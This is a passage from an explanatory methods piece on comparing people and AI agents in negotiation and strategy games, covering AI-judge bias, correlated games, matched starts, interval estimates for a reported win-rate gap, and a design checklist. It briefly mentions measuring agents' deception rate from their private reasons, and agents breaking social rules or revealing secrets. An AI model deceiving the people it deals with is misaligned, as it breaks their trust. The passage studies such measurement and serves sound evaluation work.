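Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour native speakers when they evaluate text, so a human participant who negotiates well in imperfect English could lose points that a model would not. GPT-4 was also often more lenient than the human raters on social rules and secrets, which may inflate the scores of whichever side breaks those rules or reveals secrets more often.

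PieArena's tests in 2026 found that an AI judge slightly favors its own model family, which matters only when the scores being compared are close. Training an agent on a judge's scores, as in *SOTOPIA-π*, distorts the comparison more, so a different judge or human raters should score that agent.

Raters should not know which participants are human and which are AI, and Zhou and colleagues hid this from their human raters. Some measures have no human equivalent, such as the deception rate in *Cooperate to Compete*, because it relied on agents' private reasons. One way round this is to ask people to record their plans before they talk, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

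### Repeat players and matched starts

Eighty-two games by 40 people are not 82 separate pieces of evidence about people, because somebody who wins the first game is more likely to win the second. If each person plays *k* of the *n* games, and *r* is the correlation between games by the same person, the games are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. In *Cooperate to Compete*, *k* averages 2.05. If *r* were 0.2, the 82 games would be worth 82 / 1.21, or about 68. The loss is greater when people influence one another directly. The 96 people in the hidden-profile experiment sat in groups of four, and with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group their answers would be worth about 38 independent ones.

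The scores of two players in the same conversation are also linked. SOTOPIA's averages of 5.95 for people and 4.85 for GPT-4 come from the same 40 conversations, so one player's gain was often the other's loss. An analysis that treats the scores as unrelated gets the uncertainty wrong. Researchers can avoid all of these errors by treating the largest unit that links the scores, whether a person, a group or a conversation, as one piece of evidence.

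Matched starts, like those in *Cooperate to Compete*, make better use of a small number of games. If a position is so strong that both the person and the agent win from it, the result doesn't show which is better. The statistical test that O'Neill and colleagues used for wins counts only the positions from which either the person or the agent won, but not both. Matching removes the luck of the starting position, though the dice and the opponents' choices still differ from game to game.

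Unlike people, agents can replay a position with no memory of it. *Project Deal* used this to compare models. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, two in which every agent used its Opus model and two with a mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku.

### How far apart could 41.5 and 44.6 per cent be?

People won 41.5 per cent of their games in *Cooperate to Compete* and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent. The difference is not significant (*p* = 0.86), but this doesn't show that the two are equally good, because the data are consistent with a range of differences.

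The number of games needs checking. The paper lists 82 for each, and the reported 41.5 per cent matches 34 wins in 82 games. But Gemini's reported 44.6 per cent doesn't match any whole number of wins, since 36 would make 43.9 per cent and 37 would make 45.1. It does match 33 wins in 74 games, so eight games may have been left out of the calculation, or the figure may be a mistake.

Taking 82 games for each and treating them as independent, the standard error of the difference is

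√(0.415 × 0.585 / 82 + 0.446 × 0.554 / 82) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed gap of 3.1 points, so it runs from about −12 to +18. With 74 games for Gemini, the upper end becomes +19. Allowing for repeat players, with the correlation of 0.2 assumed above, makes it −13 to +19. Matching the starts could narrow the interval somewhat, but the published percentages don't show by how much.

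The test found no difference between Gemini and people, but it could have missed a large one. The data are consistent with Gemini winning 18 percentage points more often than people, or 12 points less often. An 18-point advantage would be large in a game where an average player wins a quarter of the time.

To claim that agents and humans perform equally well, researchers have to decide beforehand the largest gap they would consider unimportant, then collect enough games to rule out anything larger. At win rates like these, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points would take about 750 independent games per group, and estimating it to within 10 points would take about 190.

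Even the clear result in that study is imprecise. People almost certainly did better than the reference agents, but their lead of 19.5 points has an interval of roughly 6 to 33 points, calculated in the same way.

### A checklist for reading or designing a comparison

- Have people and agents play in every combination, or name the missing ones.
- Give people and agents each role equally often.
- Report who the people were, how many took part, and how much training, practice and pay they had.
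- State what each side knew about the other, and ask people to guess.
- Say whose goal the score measures and who chose it.
- Pick the tasks before seeing any scores, and change the names and numbers in familiar ones.
- Publish both sets of instructions, and test advice on people as well as agents.
- Use payoffs where they exist, and check a judge model separately on people and on agents.
- Count people, groups or conversations as well as games.
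- Give the interval around every gap, and fix in advance what counts as equal.
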